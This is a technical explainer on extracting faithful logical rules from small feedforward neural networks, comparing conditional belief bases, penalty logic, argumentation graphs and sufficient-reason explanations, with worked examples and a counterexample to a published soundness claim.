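If we call either neuron N, the forward conditionals are (N|P₁) and (¬N|P₂), and the backward ones are (P₁|N) and (¬P₂|N). The two neurons therefore have identical bases, so a rule that uses only the base must give the same answer for both when P₁ and P₂ are active. That answer will be wrong for one of them, because A is active in this case and B is inactive. A rule that gives no answer avoids the error but misses a clear result for each neuron.

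So no inference rule that uses only the synaptic base can be both sound and complete for all networks, because the translation discards information the rule would need.

### The four losses

**Losing the size of the weights** makes A and B indistinguishable. Using the weights as penalties separates them. When both parents are active, the penalty is 1 for making A active and 4 for making it inactive, and these penalties are reversed for B.

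The translation loses the bias, because synaptic conditionals describe only connections. The AND and OR neurons from earlier have the same weights and differ only in their biases, so they get the same base. Using the weights as penalties distinguishes them only if we add an unconditional rule for the bias. For a bias of −15, for example, the rule is "the neuron is usually inactive", with a penalty of 15.

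**The joint effect of several parents.** Suppose a neuron has no bias and three parents with weights +4, +4 and −6. If the third parent is active, one positive parent is not enough to activate the neuron (φ(−2) ≈ 0.12), but two are (φ(2) ≈ 0.88). A synaptic conditional has only one parent in its premise, so it cannot express this. Counting conditionals gives the right result when all three parents are active, because two conditionals favour an active neuron and one favours an inactive neuron. If the third weight were −10, counting would give the same result, but the neuron would be inactive (φ(−2) ≈ 0.12). A rule that adds up influences can combine several parents reliably only if it has the size of each influence.

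**The degree of activation.** For the test input, N₁₀ outputs 0.438, so it is neither active nor inactive. It adds 0.71 to the weighted sum at N₂₀, while N₁₁ subtracts 0.97, and N₂₀ ends up ambiguous. In the best world by weight, N₁₀ is inactive and contributes nothing. Only N₁₁ influences N₂₀ in that world, so the rule wrongly concludes that N₂₀ is inactive. Exact connection weights do not prevent this error, because a world cannot represent an output of 0.438.

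### How much penalty logic preserves

Penalty logic can describe a single neuron exactly if its parents' outputs are all 0 or 1. If the neuron is inactive, it breaks the conditionals from active parents with positive weights. If it is active, it breaks those from active parents with negative weights. With the extra rule for the bias, this gives

cost of inactive − cost of active = β + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

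The right-hand side is the neuron's weighted sum, so the thresholds of ±0.847 for τ = 0.3 also apply to the difference in costs. With this margin, penalty logic could even leave some questions undecided. The margin does not help with N₂₀ and N₂₁ above, where the costs differ by 1.19 and 1.15, because their parents have intermediate outputs.

Connecting several neurons creates another problem. Penalty logic minimizes the total penalty of a world, so a conflict among the outputs can change the state of a hidden neuron. When only N₀₁ is active, its conditionals require all three hidden neurons to be active. But N₁₁ then conflicts with N₁₀ and N₁₂ over the outputs, and the lowest total penalty for such a world is 2.48. Making N₁₁ inactive adds a penalty of 0.81 but avoids most of the conflict, so the total is only 0.95. The ranking therefore implies that N₁₁ is usually inactive if N₀₁ is active,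 which contradicts the conditional (N₁₁|N₀₁) in its own base. A c-representation cannot contradict its base in this way because it must accept every conditional.

In a perceptron, the outputs don't influence the hidden layer. Penalties are better suited to symmetric networks, such as Hopfield networks, in which each connection works in both directions and the network settles into a state of low energy. Pinkas related penalty logic to these networks. For a perceptron, we could settle each layer before moving on to the next, but that amounts to running a network of step neurons.

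Each conditional is still easy to read on its own, even with a number attached. But to understand a conclusion, a reader has to compare the total costs of worlds, and the network in the running example already has 512 worlds.

### Neurons as arguments

Another approach keeps all the numbers and gives up the yes-or-no propositions. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, treats each neuron as an abstract argument. A connection with a positive weight is a support and one with a negative weight is an attack. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before any other argument affects it. The final strength of an argument a is

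s(a) = φ(ln(β(a) / (1 − β(a))) + Σ w(b, a) · s(b)), summed over the arguments b that support or attack a.

Here β(a) is the base score, not the bias. The logarithm converts the base score into a bias, so a neuron with bias θ gets the base score φ(θ). A bias of 0 gives a base score of 0.5. The base score is about 0.0000003 for the AND neuron and 0.007 for the OR neuron.

The example network becomes a graph of nine arguments with ten supports and eight attacks. The base score is the input value for each input argument and 0.5 for each hidden or output argument. The final strengths are then the network's outputs. Potyka shows that evaluating any such graph without cycles is equivalent to running the corresponding network and takes linear time.

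He also checks whether this way of computing strengths makes sense for arguments. With all weights set to 1 or −1, it satisfies nearly all of 14 properties from the literature. For example, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. Adding a supporter with strength above 0 always makes an argument stronger if the argument's base score is not 0 or 1. System Z has no comparable guarantee.

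If the graph has cycles, the strengths may never settle. Potyka proves that they settle if the largest weight times the largest number of parents is below 4. In one of his examples this product is 4.2, and the strengths end up alternating between two states.

| Formalism | Weight sizes | Bias | Joint effects | Degrees | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic base with System Z | no | no | no | no | short rules |
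| Lexicographic closure, c-representation | no | no | by number of parents, not by strength | no | short rules, with layers or penalties |
| Penalty logic with the network's weights | yes | with an extra rule | exact for parents at 0 or 1 | no | rules with numbers, and the total cost of whole worlds |
| Weighted knowledge base, φ-coherent | yes | with an extra input | yes | yes | one weighted inclusion per connection |
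| Argumentation graph | yes | yes | yes | yes | a graph as large as the network |

The argumentation graph loses no information because it is the network's computation with new names, but Potyka acknowledges that its size and density make it hard to understand. Like the network, it handles one input at a time, whereas entailment from the φ-coherent knowledge base covers many inputs.

### Making the graph smaller

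*SpArX* (2023), by Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, shrinks the network before turning it into a graph. The method groups hidden neurons with similar activations and merges each group into one. Applied to the running network, a merge of this kind shows what can go wrong. N₁₀ and N₁₂ have similar outputs for the test input, 0.438 and 0.504. Suppose we replace them with one neuron, averaging their incoming weights and adding up their outgoing ones:

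| | Original | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| N₂₂ for (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| N₂₂ for (0, 0, 1) | 0.721 | 0.807 |
| Effect on N₂₂ | N₁₀ supports (1.31), N₁₂ attacks (−0.14) | merged neuron supports (1.17) |

The merged network is accurate for the input that the merge was based on, but less accurate for the other input, where N₁₀ and N₁₂ behave very differently. The graph no longer contains the attack from N₁₂, although N₂₂ is active in both cases.

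Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, measured this kind of loss in 2025. They scored how much each argument and each relation (a support or attack) influences an output, before and after merging, on four standard datasets. When they removed 20% of the hidden neurons, this share of the ten highest-scoring items stayed in the top ten:

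| Dataset | Arguments | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 58% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 25% |
| Cancer | 78% | 27% |
| COMPAS | 88% | 31% |

A user of the smaller graph can therefore be more confident about which arguments matter than about which supports and attacks matter. The comparison is rough, because the researchers used different scoring methods for the two columns and tested relations only on networks with at most ten neurons per layer. Both methods also ignore the weights of the relations, so neurons A and B would again have the same graph, with a strength of φ(1 − 1) = 0.5 when both parents are at 1.

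Peacock and colleagues also tried to transfer results from the small graph back to the full one. They calculated how the small graph's weights would have to change for an output to reach a desired strength, then divided each new weight equally among the original connections. The full graph reached the desired strength in at most 21% of cases, although its output usually moved closer. Merging had removed the information about how influence was distributed among the original connections.

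Errors can also accumulate in deep networks, because each merged layer changes the input to the next. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, therefore merge one layer at a time and recalculate the activations before grouping the next layer. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples, this reduced the output error of a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons by about 21%, from 0.0131 to 0.0104. The error in the hidden activations fell by only 6%, from 0.4342 to 0.4084.

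## Can a more careful propositional translation be faithful?

Wilhelm and colleagues repair the naive translation by using the weights to find sets of parents whose states guarantee that a neuron is active or inactive. They turn only these guarantees into conditionals and then discard the weights. The result is still a plain propositional belief base for System Z.

### Finding the guarantees

A sufficient activator of a neuron N consists of two sets of N's parents, A⁺ and A⁻, with no neuron in both. If all neurons in A⁺ are active and all neurons in A⁻ are inactive, then N is active, regardless of the states of its other parents. A sufficient inactivator is defined the same way, except that N is then inactive.

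To test a candidate, it is enough to look at the worst case. Outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted sum at N is lowest when the parents have these outputs:

| Parent's weight | Parent in A⁺ | Parent in A⁻ | Parent in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1 − τ | 0 | 0 |
| negative | 1 | τ | 1 |

N must still be active in this case, which gives the inequality

β + (1 − τ) · (positive weights from A⁺) + τ · (negative weights from A⁻) + (all other negative weights) ≥ ln((1 − τ)/τ)

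Each bracket stands for the sum of those weights. The right-hand side, about 0.847 for τ = 0.3, is the weighted sum at which a logistic neuron outputs exactly 1 − τ. If the inequality fails, the values in the table are a combination of outputs that does not make N active, so the test never rejects a candidate that works for all outputs between 0 and 1.

N₁₁ has weights of 0.91, 0.81 and −0.09 for its three inputs. If the first two inputs are active, the lowest possible weighted sum is 0.7 · (0.91 + 0.81) − 0.09 = 1.114, and φ(1.114) is about 0.753, so N₁₁ is active. If we know only that the first input, N₀₀, is active, the lowest possible sum is 0.7 · 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.547, and the output could be as low as 0.633. The first two inputs together are therefore a sufficient activator of N₁₁, but the first alone is not.

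For inactivators, the test uses the highest possible sum. If N₀₀ and N₀₂ are active and N₀₁ is inactive, the output of N₁₀ is at most 0.239, so N₁₀ is inactive. Without the condition on N₀₁, the output could reach 0.427.

Adding more parents to an activator always gives another activator, so only the minimal ones matter. A minimal activator lists parents with positive weights as active and parents with negative weights as inactive, because any other requirement leaves the worst case unchanged. Each neuron here has three parents, and so eight candidates to test, but wider layers have many more. AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) describes a similar search, which looks for all subsets of a neuron's weights that sum to more than the negative of its bias. For example, with weights of 5, 3 and 3 and a bias of −4, this search gives the rule x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃).

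### The extracted belief base

Each neuron with at least one activator gets a conditional whose premise lists its minimal activators, joined by "or". Inactivators give a second conditional in the same way. At τ = 0.3, the running network has six conditionals:

| If | then usually | Worst-case output |
|---|---|---|
| N₀₀ ∧ ¬N₀₁ ∧ N₀₂ | ¬N₁₀ | 0.239 |
| N₀₀ ∧ N₀₁ | N₁₁ | 0.753 |
| N₀₂ | N₁₂ | 0.717 |
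| N₁₀ ∧ ¬N₁₁ ∧ N₁₂ | N₂₀ | 0.706 |
| N₁₀ ∧ ¬N₁₁ ∧ N₁₂ | ¬N₂₁ | 0.240 |
| N₁₁ ∨ (N₁₀ ∧ ¬N₁₂) | N₂₂ | 0.707 for N₁₁, 0.706 for N₁₀ ∧ ¬N₁₂ |

For the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), the second conditional gives N₁₁, and the last one then gives N₂₂. A world with these inputs can have rank 0 if N₂₂ is active. If N₂₂ is inactive, the world violates at least one of the two conditionals and has rank 1. The base therefore classifies the input correctly. It also implies nothing about N₂₀ and N₂₁, which are ambiguous in the network. Counting, penalties and lexicographic closure all got these two outputs wrong.

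Wilhelm and colleagues prove that an extracted base is always consistent. No neuron can have an activator and an inactivator that are satisfied at the same time, because its output would then have to be both at least 1 − τ and at most τ. We can therefore start from any pattern of inputs and set the states of the neurons layer by layer without violating a conditional.

So every input pattern has at least one world of rank 0. A conclusion about an output then follows in System Z exactly when it holds in all worlds that contain the input pattern and break no conditional. Ordinary propositional logic gives the same conclusions if we read each conditional as a strict "if–then". Reading the conditionals as "usually" instead doesn't change the conclusions, as expected, since the conditionals come from guarantees and have no exceptions in the network.

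### How much the base leaves out

Since the network activates N₂₂ for every input at τ = 0.3, a complete base would entail that N₂₂ is active without any premises. The extracted base entails this only when N₀₀ and N₀₁ are both active, which requires both inputs to be at least 0.7. That is true of 0.3 · 0.3 = 9% of the input space. This figure and the others in this part are additional calculations, not results from the paper.

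The base never draws a conclusion about the other outputs. It misses almost nothing, since N₂₀ is ambiguous for every input and N₂₁ is ambiguous everywhere except in a tiny corner around (0, 1, 1), where its output drops to 0.2998 and it is barely inactive.

Wilhelm and colleagues suggest increasing τ if a neuron has no conditional. This also makes existing conditionals easier to apply, because more outputs count as active or inactive:

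| τ | When the base concludes that N₂₂ is active | Share of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never | 0% |
| 0.3 | N₀₀ and N₀₁ are active | 9% |
| 0.4 | N₀₀ is active, or N₀₁ is active and N₀₂ is inactive | 49.6% |
| 0.45 | N₀₀ or N₀₁ is active | 69.8% |

However, the conclusion is weaker, because at τ = 0.45 "active" means only an output of at least 0.55. The share stays below 75% however close τ gets to 0.5.

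For N₁₀, no value of τ produces an activator. An activator has to work for all inputs with the same pattern, and the most favourable pattern is an active N₀₁ with the other two inputs inactive. At τ = 0.3, the worst case for this pattern is the input (0.3, 0.7, 0.3), which gives a sum of 0.7 · 1.23 − 0.3 · (1.27 + 0.91) = 0.207 and an output of only 0.552. A smaller τ raises this sum, but it raises the required sum faster. Yet the input (0, 1, 0) does activate N₁₀, with an output of 0.774. N₁₀ is therefore a counterexample, from Wilhelm and colleagues' own network, to their remark that a neuron that can be activated has a sufficient activator.

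A second loss occurs between the hidden layer and the outputs. The worst-case test allows every parent to have any output from 0 to 1, but the hidden neurons have narrower ranges:

| Neuron | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| N₁₀ | 0.102 | 0.774 |
| N₁₁ | 0.478 | 0.848 |
| N₁₂ | 0.392 | 0.903 |

N₁₁ and N₁₂ are never inactive at τ = 0.3, so the conditionals for N₂₀ and N₂₁ and the second activator of N₂₂ never apply to an actual input. With no information about the inputs, the original test guarantees only that N₂₂ outputs at least φ(−0.14), or 0.465. Using the ranges in the table would raise this lower bound to 0.669, which is enough at τ = 0.34 to conclude without any premise that N₂₂ is active for every input.

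### A counterexample to the soundness claim

The central result about the extracted base, Proposition 6, is that if we can infer with System Z from the active and inactive inputs that an output neuron is active, the network activates that neuron too, and likewise for inactive neurons. Wilhelm and colleagues summarize this as the base not "inventing" inferences. The proposition is false when stated for all inputs, including those with ambiguous values, which the translation leaves out of the premise.

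The following network is a counterexample. It is not from the paper, and it has not been through peer review, but it is small enough to check with a calculator. It has one input X, two hidden neurons and one output Y, and τ is again 0.3:

- H₁ = φ(10X − 6.1)
- H₂ = φ(−10X + 3.9)
- Y = φ(10H₁ + 10H₂ − 6.1)

If X is active, the sum at H₁ is at least 10 · 0.7 − 6.1 = 0.9, so H₁ is active. If X is inactive, the sum at H₂ is at least −10 · 0.3 + 3.9 = 0.9, so H₂ is active. Either hidden neuron is enough to activate Y, because 10 · 0.7 − 6.1 is again 0.9. The extracted base therefore contains

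(H₁|X), (H₂|¬X) and (Y|H₁ ∨ H₂).

It also contains (¬H₁|¬X) and (¬H₂|X), which make no difference to the result.

Now let X be 0.5. This input is ambiguous, so the premise is empty, and any conclusion about Y must come from the base alone. In every world of rank 0, X is either true, which implies H₁ and then Y, or false, which implies H₂ and then Y. Y is active in all of these worlds, so System Z infers that Y is active.

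In the network, both hidden neurons output φ(−1.1), or about 0.250. The sum at Y is 10 · 0.250 + 10 · 0.250 − 6.1, or about −1.1, so Y outputs 0.249 and is inactive.

| X | H₁ | H₂ | Y | State of Y in the network | Conclusion of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.870 | 0.941 | active | active |
| 0.4 | 0.109 | 0.475 | 0.436 | ambiguous | active |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.249 | inactive | active |
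| 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.109 | 0.436 | ambiguous | active |
| 0.8 | 0.870 | 0.016 | 0.941 | active | active |

The base is wrong for all values of X between about 0.335 and 0.665, a third of the input space. Between about 0.447 and 0.553, its conclusion is the opposite of the network's.

The gap is near the end of the published proof. The proof correctly establishes that every world of rank 0 has an active Y because of the conditional for Y. The next step, that the input satisfies at least one sufficient activator of Y, doesn't follow. The proof has shown only that each *world* satisfies one, and different worlds can satisfy different ones. Here, the worlds with X satisfy {H₁} and the worlds without X satisfy {H₂}, which covers every world. But the actual input satisfies neither, because its value for X is 0.5, which is neither at least 0.7 nor at most 0.3.

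Reasoning backward from a neuron to its parents fails for the same reason. H₁ is active in every rank-0 world with X, so we can infer from the base that X is inactive if H₁ is inactive. But at X = 0.52, H₁ outputs φ(−0.9) = 0.289, so H₁ is inactive while X is ambiguous. Proposition 6 does not cover such inferences. Wilhelm and colleagues plan to add "necessary" activators and inactivators, which they hope will bound the network's classifications from the other side.

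They do not seem to have published a correction or a sequel on networks. Hahn's later work is on other topics. The bibliography page *Alexander Hahn* lists papers from 2025 on forgetting and on explaining changes in ranking functions, and *Equivalence and Splitting Techniques for Ranking Functions in Knowledge Representation* (Hahn, 2025) deals with belief change.

### When the claim holds

Proposition 6 does hold for networks with one hidden layer if none of the inputs is ambiguous. Suppose the base concludes that an output neuron N is active:

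1. The premise fixes every input as active or inactive, so it settles which activators and inactivators of the hidden neurons are satisfied. Where one is satisfied, the hidden neuron has the same state in the network and in every rank-0 world. The other hidden neurons are free, and rank-0 worlds contain every combination of their states.
2. Take a rank-0 world that is as unfavourable to N as possible, in which every free parent with a positive weight is inactive and every free parent with a negative weight is active.
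3. N is active in this world too. It must therefore satisfy one of N's minimal activators, because otherwise we could make N inactive without breaking any conditional.
4. That activator cannot contain a free neuron. Minimal activators list parents with positive weights as active and parents with negative weights as inactive, and the free neurons are all in the opposite state.
5. The activator therefore consists only of neurons whose states are the same in the network, so the network activates N.

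The same argument, with the directions reversed, applies to an inactive N. The second step fails if an input is ambiguous. In the counterexample, raising X makes H₁ more active and H₂ less active, so neither state of X is the unfavourable one for Y.

With two hidden layers, the claim can fail even if all inputs are exactly 0 or 1, since a neuron in the first hidden layer can take the place of X. Suppose X is a hidden neuron with output φ(0.1 · input). Its output is always between 0.5 and 0.525, so it has no activator or inactivator, and the base still implies that Y is active, although Y is inactive in the network for every input.

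A stricter inference procedure avoids the problem at any depth. We start with the inputs that are active or inactive, and add a neuron's state only once we have established the state of every neuron in one of its activators or inactivators. Each step is sound by the definition of an activator, so the final conclusion is too. For the network in the running example, this gives the same conclusions about the outputs as System Z. For the counterexample, it gives no conclusions about the outputs at X = 0.5. The procedure omits reasoning by cases, which both System Z and classical logic rely on, and needs no ranking of worlds.

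### Sufficient reasons for a single prediction

A separate line of research applies the idea of a sufficient set to the whole network, one prediction at a time. A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of input features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no feature can be left out. Researchers also call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input can have several.

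For the running network, N₂₂ is active for every input, so the minimal sufficient reason for "N₂₂ is active" is the empty set. The extracted base gives N₀₀ and N₀₁ as the reason, which wrongly suggests that N₂₂'s activation depends on those two inputs.

The two notions also differ on a single neuron, because a sufficient reason uses exact values. Take the input (1, 0.8, 0), which activates N₁₁. Fixing the first two inputs guarantees this, and so does fixing the first and third, since the sum is then at least 0.91 · 1 − 0.09 · 0 = 0.91. But an active N₀₀ and an inactive N₀₂ are not a sufficient activator, because these states also allow values of 0.7 and 0.3, for which the sum could be as low as 0.61.

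*Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026) distinguishes local explanations, which account for the decision on one input, from global ones, which describe the classifier as a whole. Sufficient reasons for one prediction are local, while the extracted conditionals are global and must hold for every input with the same pattern.

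The standard way to find a minimal reason starts with all the features and tries to free them one by one. After each attempt, a verifier checks whether the prediction could now change. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), the number of checks grows linearly with the number of features, but each check is an NP-complete problem. Testing the features separately and then freeing all those that passed is unsafe because, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*, two features may be irrelevant individually but critical together. For example, when both inputs of the OR neuron with weights of 10 and a bias of −5 are 1, the neuron stays active if either one drops to 0, but not if both do.

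A minimal reason may not be the smallest one. In one of Boumazouza and colleagues' examples, the second and third features together form a minimal reason, although the first feature alone is sufficient. Finding the smallest reason is much harder. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove that this problem is Σᵖ₂-complete, a level above NP, for networks with ReLU activations. They also prove that even approximating the smallest size within a factor of nearly √n, where n is the number of features, is Σᵖ₂-hard.

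Restricting the network can make the problem easier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies networks that add up the outputs of separate components, each of which takes a single feature as input. For these, a linear number of checks finds the smallest reason. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, then allow each component to take a few features. Once components can share features, the problem is Σᵖ₂-hard again, even if each component takes at most some fixed number of them.

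Their way around this resembles the test for activators. A set of features is *strongly* sufficient if the prediction survives even when each component chooses its own values for the free features. In one of their examples, two components share the feature x₂:

| | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 in both | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 in both | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 in the first, 1 in the second | −2 | −2 | −4 |

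The prediction is positive if the total is at least 0. Fixing the other two features is sufficient, because x₂ must have the same value in both components and the total is then always 1. Fixing them is not strongly sufficient because of the last row, which cannot occur in the actual network.

Strong sufficiency covers impossible combinations as well as all the possible ones, so it can miss a reason but never allows a false one. The test for activators also covers impossible combinations when it treats the hidden neurons as independent, because they share the same inputs. System Z, by contrast, omits a possible case for ambiguous neurons. It allows only the values "true" and "false" for X, but X can also be 0.5, which changes the result.

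On nine datasets, Refaeli and colleagues compared their method with freeing features one by one, allowing each feature to vary by up to 0.1. On the Adult dataset, strongly sufficient reasons contained 25.7% of the features on average and took about a minute to find. Freeing features in a fixed order gave reasons with 45.2% of the features and took more than half an hour. The stricter requirement led to smaller reasons on four of the nine datasets, because the one-by-one method depends heavily on the order of the features. On COMPAS, strongly sufficient reasons were larger, with 50.6% of the features compared with 39.9% for the better of the two one-by-one methods.

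For image networks, Boumazouza and colleagues calculate bounds on how much each feature can affect the prediction and use them to free many features at once. They then pass the remaining ones to VeriX+, an earlier method, which makes the result minimal. The table compares this combination with VeriX+ alone on handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), for fully connected (FC) and convolutional (CNN) networks:

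| Network | Average size, VeriX+ | Average size, combination | Time, VeriX+ | Time, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 280.2 | 224.4 | 13.9 s | 13.7 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 159.8 | 113.5 | 56.7 s | 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, FC | 313.4 | 332.7 | 56.2 s | 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 338.3 | 322.4 | 185.0 s | 138.1 s |

The combination was faster on all four networks, but its reasons were slightly larger on one of them. The guarantees hold only when each pixel changes by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs. Even so, the smallest reasons fix more than 100 pixels on average, far more than a person could read in a rule.

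Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a reason along with each prediction. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features outside the proposed reason changed, and it is penalised for changing its prediction and for giving a large reason. The trained network produces reasons quickly, but the training only encourages them to be sufficient and does not prove that they are.

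## Which network structures resist a faithful logical encoding?

The extracted belief base for the running network has only six conditionals with short premises, partly because every neuron has just three parents. In larger or differently built networks, the chosen logic may have no statement that matches what a neuron does. Or matching statements may exist, but there may be too many to write down, or people may be unable to understand them. Which of these happens depends as much on the logic as on the network. Most of the small networks below are illustrations not taken from any paper.

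### Many small weights

A neuron with a bias of −5 and 100 parents, each with a weight of 0.1, can have about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ minimal activators. At τ = 0.3, an active parent is only guaranteed to output at least 0.7, so k active parents guarantee a weighted sum of at least 0.07k − 5. This first reaches the required 0.847 at k = 84, so any 84 of the 100 parents form a minimal activator. Listing these activators at a billion per second would take about 43 years. The neuron has just as many minimal inactivators, because it also takes 84 inactive parents to guarantee that it is inactive.

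The number of conditionals does not reflect this growth. Wilhelm and colleagues regard their base as more abstract than a synaptic one because it has fewer conditionals. This neuron would get only two conditionals instead of 100, but each premise would have 1.3 × 10¹⁸ alternatives, and each alternative would mention 84 neurons.

A more complete description would be even longer. If the parents could output only 0 or 1, 59 active parents would be enough, and the number of minimal activators would rise to about 2 × 10²⁸.

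Researchers have known about this problem since the early 1990s. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe "subset" algorithms, which look for sets of connections strong enough to activate a neuron. The work of finding them all grows with the number of subsets, so every implementation they knew of used shortcuts, such as a limit on rule length. Their own version limited the number of rules per neuron and still produced about 300 rules for each of two tasks from molecular biology. Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger, in *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, use a search tree to skip many candidates and report good average running times. But no search method can help with the neuron above, because the result itself is too long.

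A different kind of rule solves the problem: "if at least 84 of these 100 parents are active, the neuron is active". Towell and Shavlik noticed that their long lists often contained such "m of n" rules. In one of their examples, B, C and D have the same weight for A, and E has the negative of that weight. The subset search returns four rules, which they replace with a single one: if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} are true, then A. Their algorithm, MofN, looks for these rules directly:

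1. Group a neuron's connections by weight, merging groups that are less than 0.25 apart.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that cannot change whether the neuron is active, or that never do so on the training examples.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases.
5. Write one rule for each neuron and simplify it to "m of n" where possible.

The resulting rules were nearly as accurate as the networks. But these networks were unusually suitable for rule extraction, because the researchers had built them from rules before training. Their important weights were large and already formed loose groups.

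For other networks, averaging can be harmful. Suppose that 50 of the 100 parents have a weight of 0.05 and the other 50 a weight of 0.15, with the bias still at −5:

| Active parents (output 1, all others 0) | Number active | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 with weight 0.15 | 45 | 1.75 | 0.852 |
| 50 with weight 0.05 and 5 with weight 0.15 | 55 | −1.75 | 0.148 |

MofN would merge the two groups, since their weights differ by only 0.1. A rule of the form "at least m of 100" would then have to apply to 45 active parents but not to 55, which is impossible for any m. The correct rule counts the heavier parents three times and requires a total of at least 117. That rule is still short, but if all 100 weights differed, it would be the neuron's own formula. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that unless we copy a neuron and all its connections, the rules can both miss correct conclusions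 and draw false ones, generally because many small weights add up.

Plain propositional logic can also express "at least 84 of 100" if we introduce helper propositions. Let S(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i parents are active. It is true exactly when S(i − 1, j) is true, or when parent i is active and S(i − 1, j − 1) is true. At most 8,400 such definitions replace the 1.3 × 10¹⁸ alternatives. The size therefore comes from writing premises as an "or" of "ands", as Wilhelm and colleagues do. For the same neuron, a weighted knowledge base needs only 101 inclusions, one of them for the bias.

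### Inputs that pull in both directions

In the running network, N₀₀ lowers N₁₀ and raises N₁₁, and both of these raise N₂₂. N₀₀ therefore lowers N₂₂ through N₁₀ and raises it through N₁₁. If a network has no such conflicts, each input either only raises or only lowers a given output, which makes extraction much easier. Suppose ten inputs can only raise an output, and activating the first three is enough to make it active. Then one run of the network is enough to establish that the output is active for all 128 on-off patterns in which these three are active.

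Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, use an ordering of the inputs to skip unnecessary runs in this way. They prove that their extraction is sound and complete for regular networks, which are roughly those whose weights have no conflicts of this kind. A non-regular network always contains smaller regular parts, so they extract rules from these parts and combine them. They prove that the combined rules are still sound but do not claim completeness.

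In *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks*, Mayer-Eichberger (2006) writes that the method of Garcez and his co-authors loses both soundness and completeness on arbitrary networks. He says this in passing and gives no counterexample, so the published soundness proof is better evidence. The loss of completeness is plausible, because combining guarantees for separate neurons also left gaps in the running network.

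Conflicting influences also explain the counterexample to Wilhelm and colleagues' soundness claim, where X raises Y through H₁ and lowers it through H₂. Without such conflicts, the claim holds for all inputs and at any depth. The proof for one hidden layer extends to this case, although their paper doesn't include the extension. Each earlier neuron has one state that favours activating an output N and one that does not, so we can again take a rank-0 world in which everything left open is in its unfavourable state. If N is active in this world, its minimal activator contains only favourable states. Each of these is either the actual state of an input or follows from another satisfied activator or inactivator, which also contains only favourable states. N's activation therefore traces back to inputs that have the same states in the network, so the network activates N too.

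Conflicts also make the extraction problem computationally hard. A list of clauses such as "x or not y or z" can be encoded as a network with one hidden neuron per clause, active when that clause is true, and an output neuron that is active when all the hidden neurons are. Some input activates the output if and only if all the clauses can be true together, and deciding whether they can is the standard NP-complete problem. A sound and complete extraction would solve this problem, because it would produce a rule for the output if and only if the output can be active. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can extract sound and complete rules from every network, even in cases where the correct result is an empty list. Without conflicts, a single run of the network, with every input set to the value that favours the output, shows whether the output can be active.

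A network can have more than one complete set of rules. In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler study networks of step neurons run on every possible input. They call a set of rules reduced if no premise repeats or contradicts itself and no rule is redundant because another has the same conclusion and fewer conditions. If rules without negation can describe the network, there is exactly one reduced set, and it is also the smallest. To see why, suppose one reduced set contains a rule that another lacks. The second set must cover the same case with a rule that has fewer conditions. The first set must then cover that case with a rule that has no more conditions than the second set's rule, which makes the original rule redundant.

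With negation, this no longer works. Mayer-Eichberger gives an example in which an output p is active unless the inputs p, q and r are all in the same state. Three rules describe it, but so do three others:

| One description | Another description |
|---|---|
| r and not p | q and not p |
| q and not r | r and not q |
| p and not q | p and not r |

Each column covers the same six input patterns. A reader who saw only the left column might conclude that the network detects r without p, but would reach a different conclusion from the right column alone. Both descriptions are faithful, but neither shows how the network computes its output.

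### Parity

A parity network has an active output if the number of active inputs is odd. This function is the worst case for an "or of ands" description. Suppose one of the "ands" leaves out an input. Switching that input changes the correct answer but not whether the "and" is true, so the description is wrong in one of the two cases. Every "and" must therefore mention all n inputs, so it covers only one input pattern. The description needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules, one for each pattern with an odd number of active inputs. One of Lehmann and colleagues' examples includes a small case that needs two rules because the output is active if both inputs are active or neither is.

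But a network can compute the parity of n inputs with only n hidden neurons. Suppose hidden neuron Hₖ is active if at least k inputs are active, and the weights from the hidden neurons to the output alternate between positive and negative. For 100 inputs, a single "m of n" rule then describes the output neuron, which is active if at least 51 of H₁, ¬H₂, H₃, ¬H₄, …, H₉₉, ¬H₁₀₀ are true. With three active inputs, for example, H₁, H₃ and the 49 negations from ¬H₄ to ¬H₁₀₀ are true, for a total of 51. With four active inputs, ¬H₄ becomes false and the total drops to 50.

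| Inputs | Rules in the shortest "or of ands" | "m of n" rules with hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 512 | 11 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 21 |
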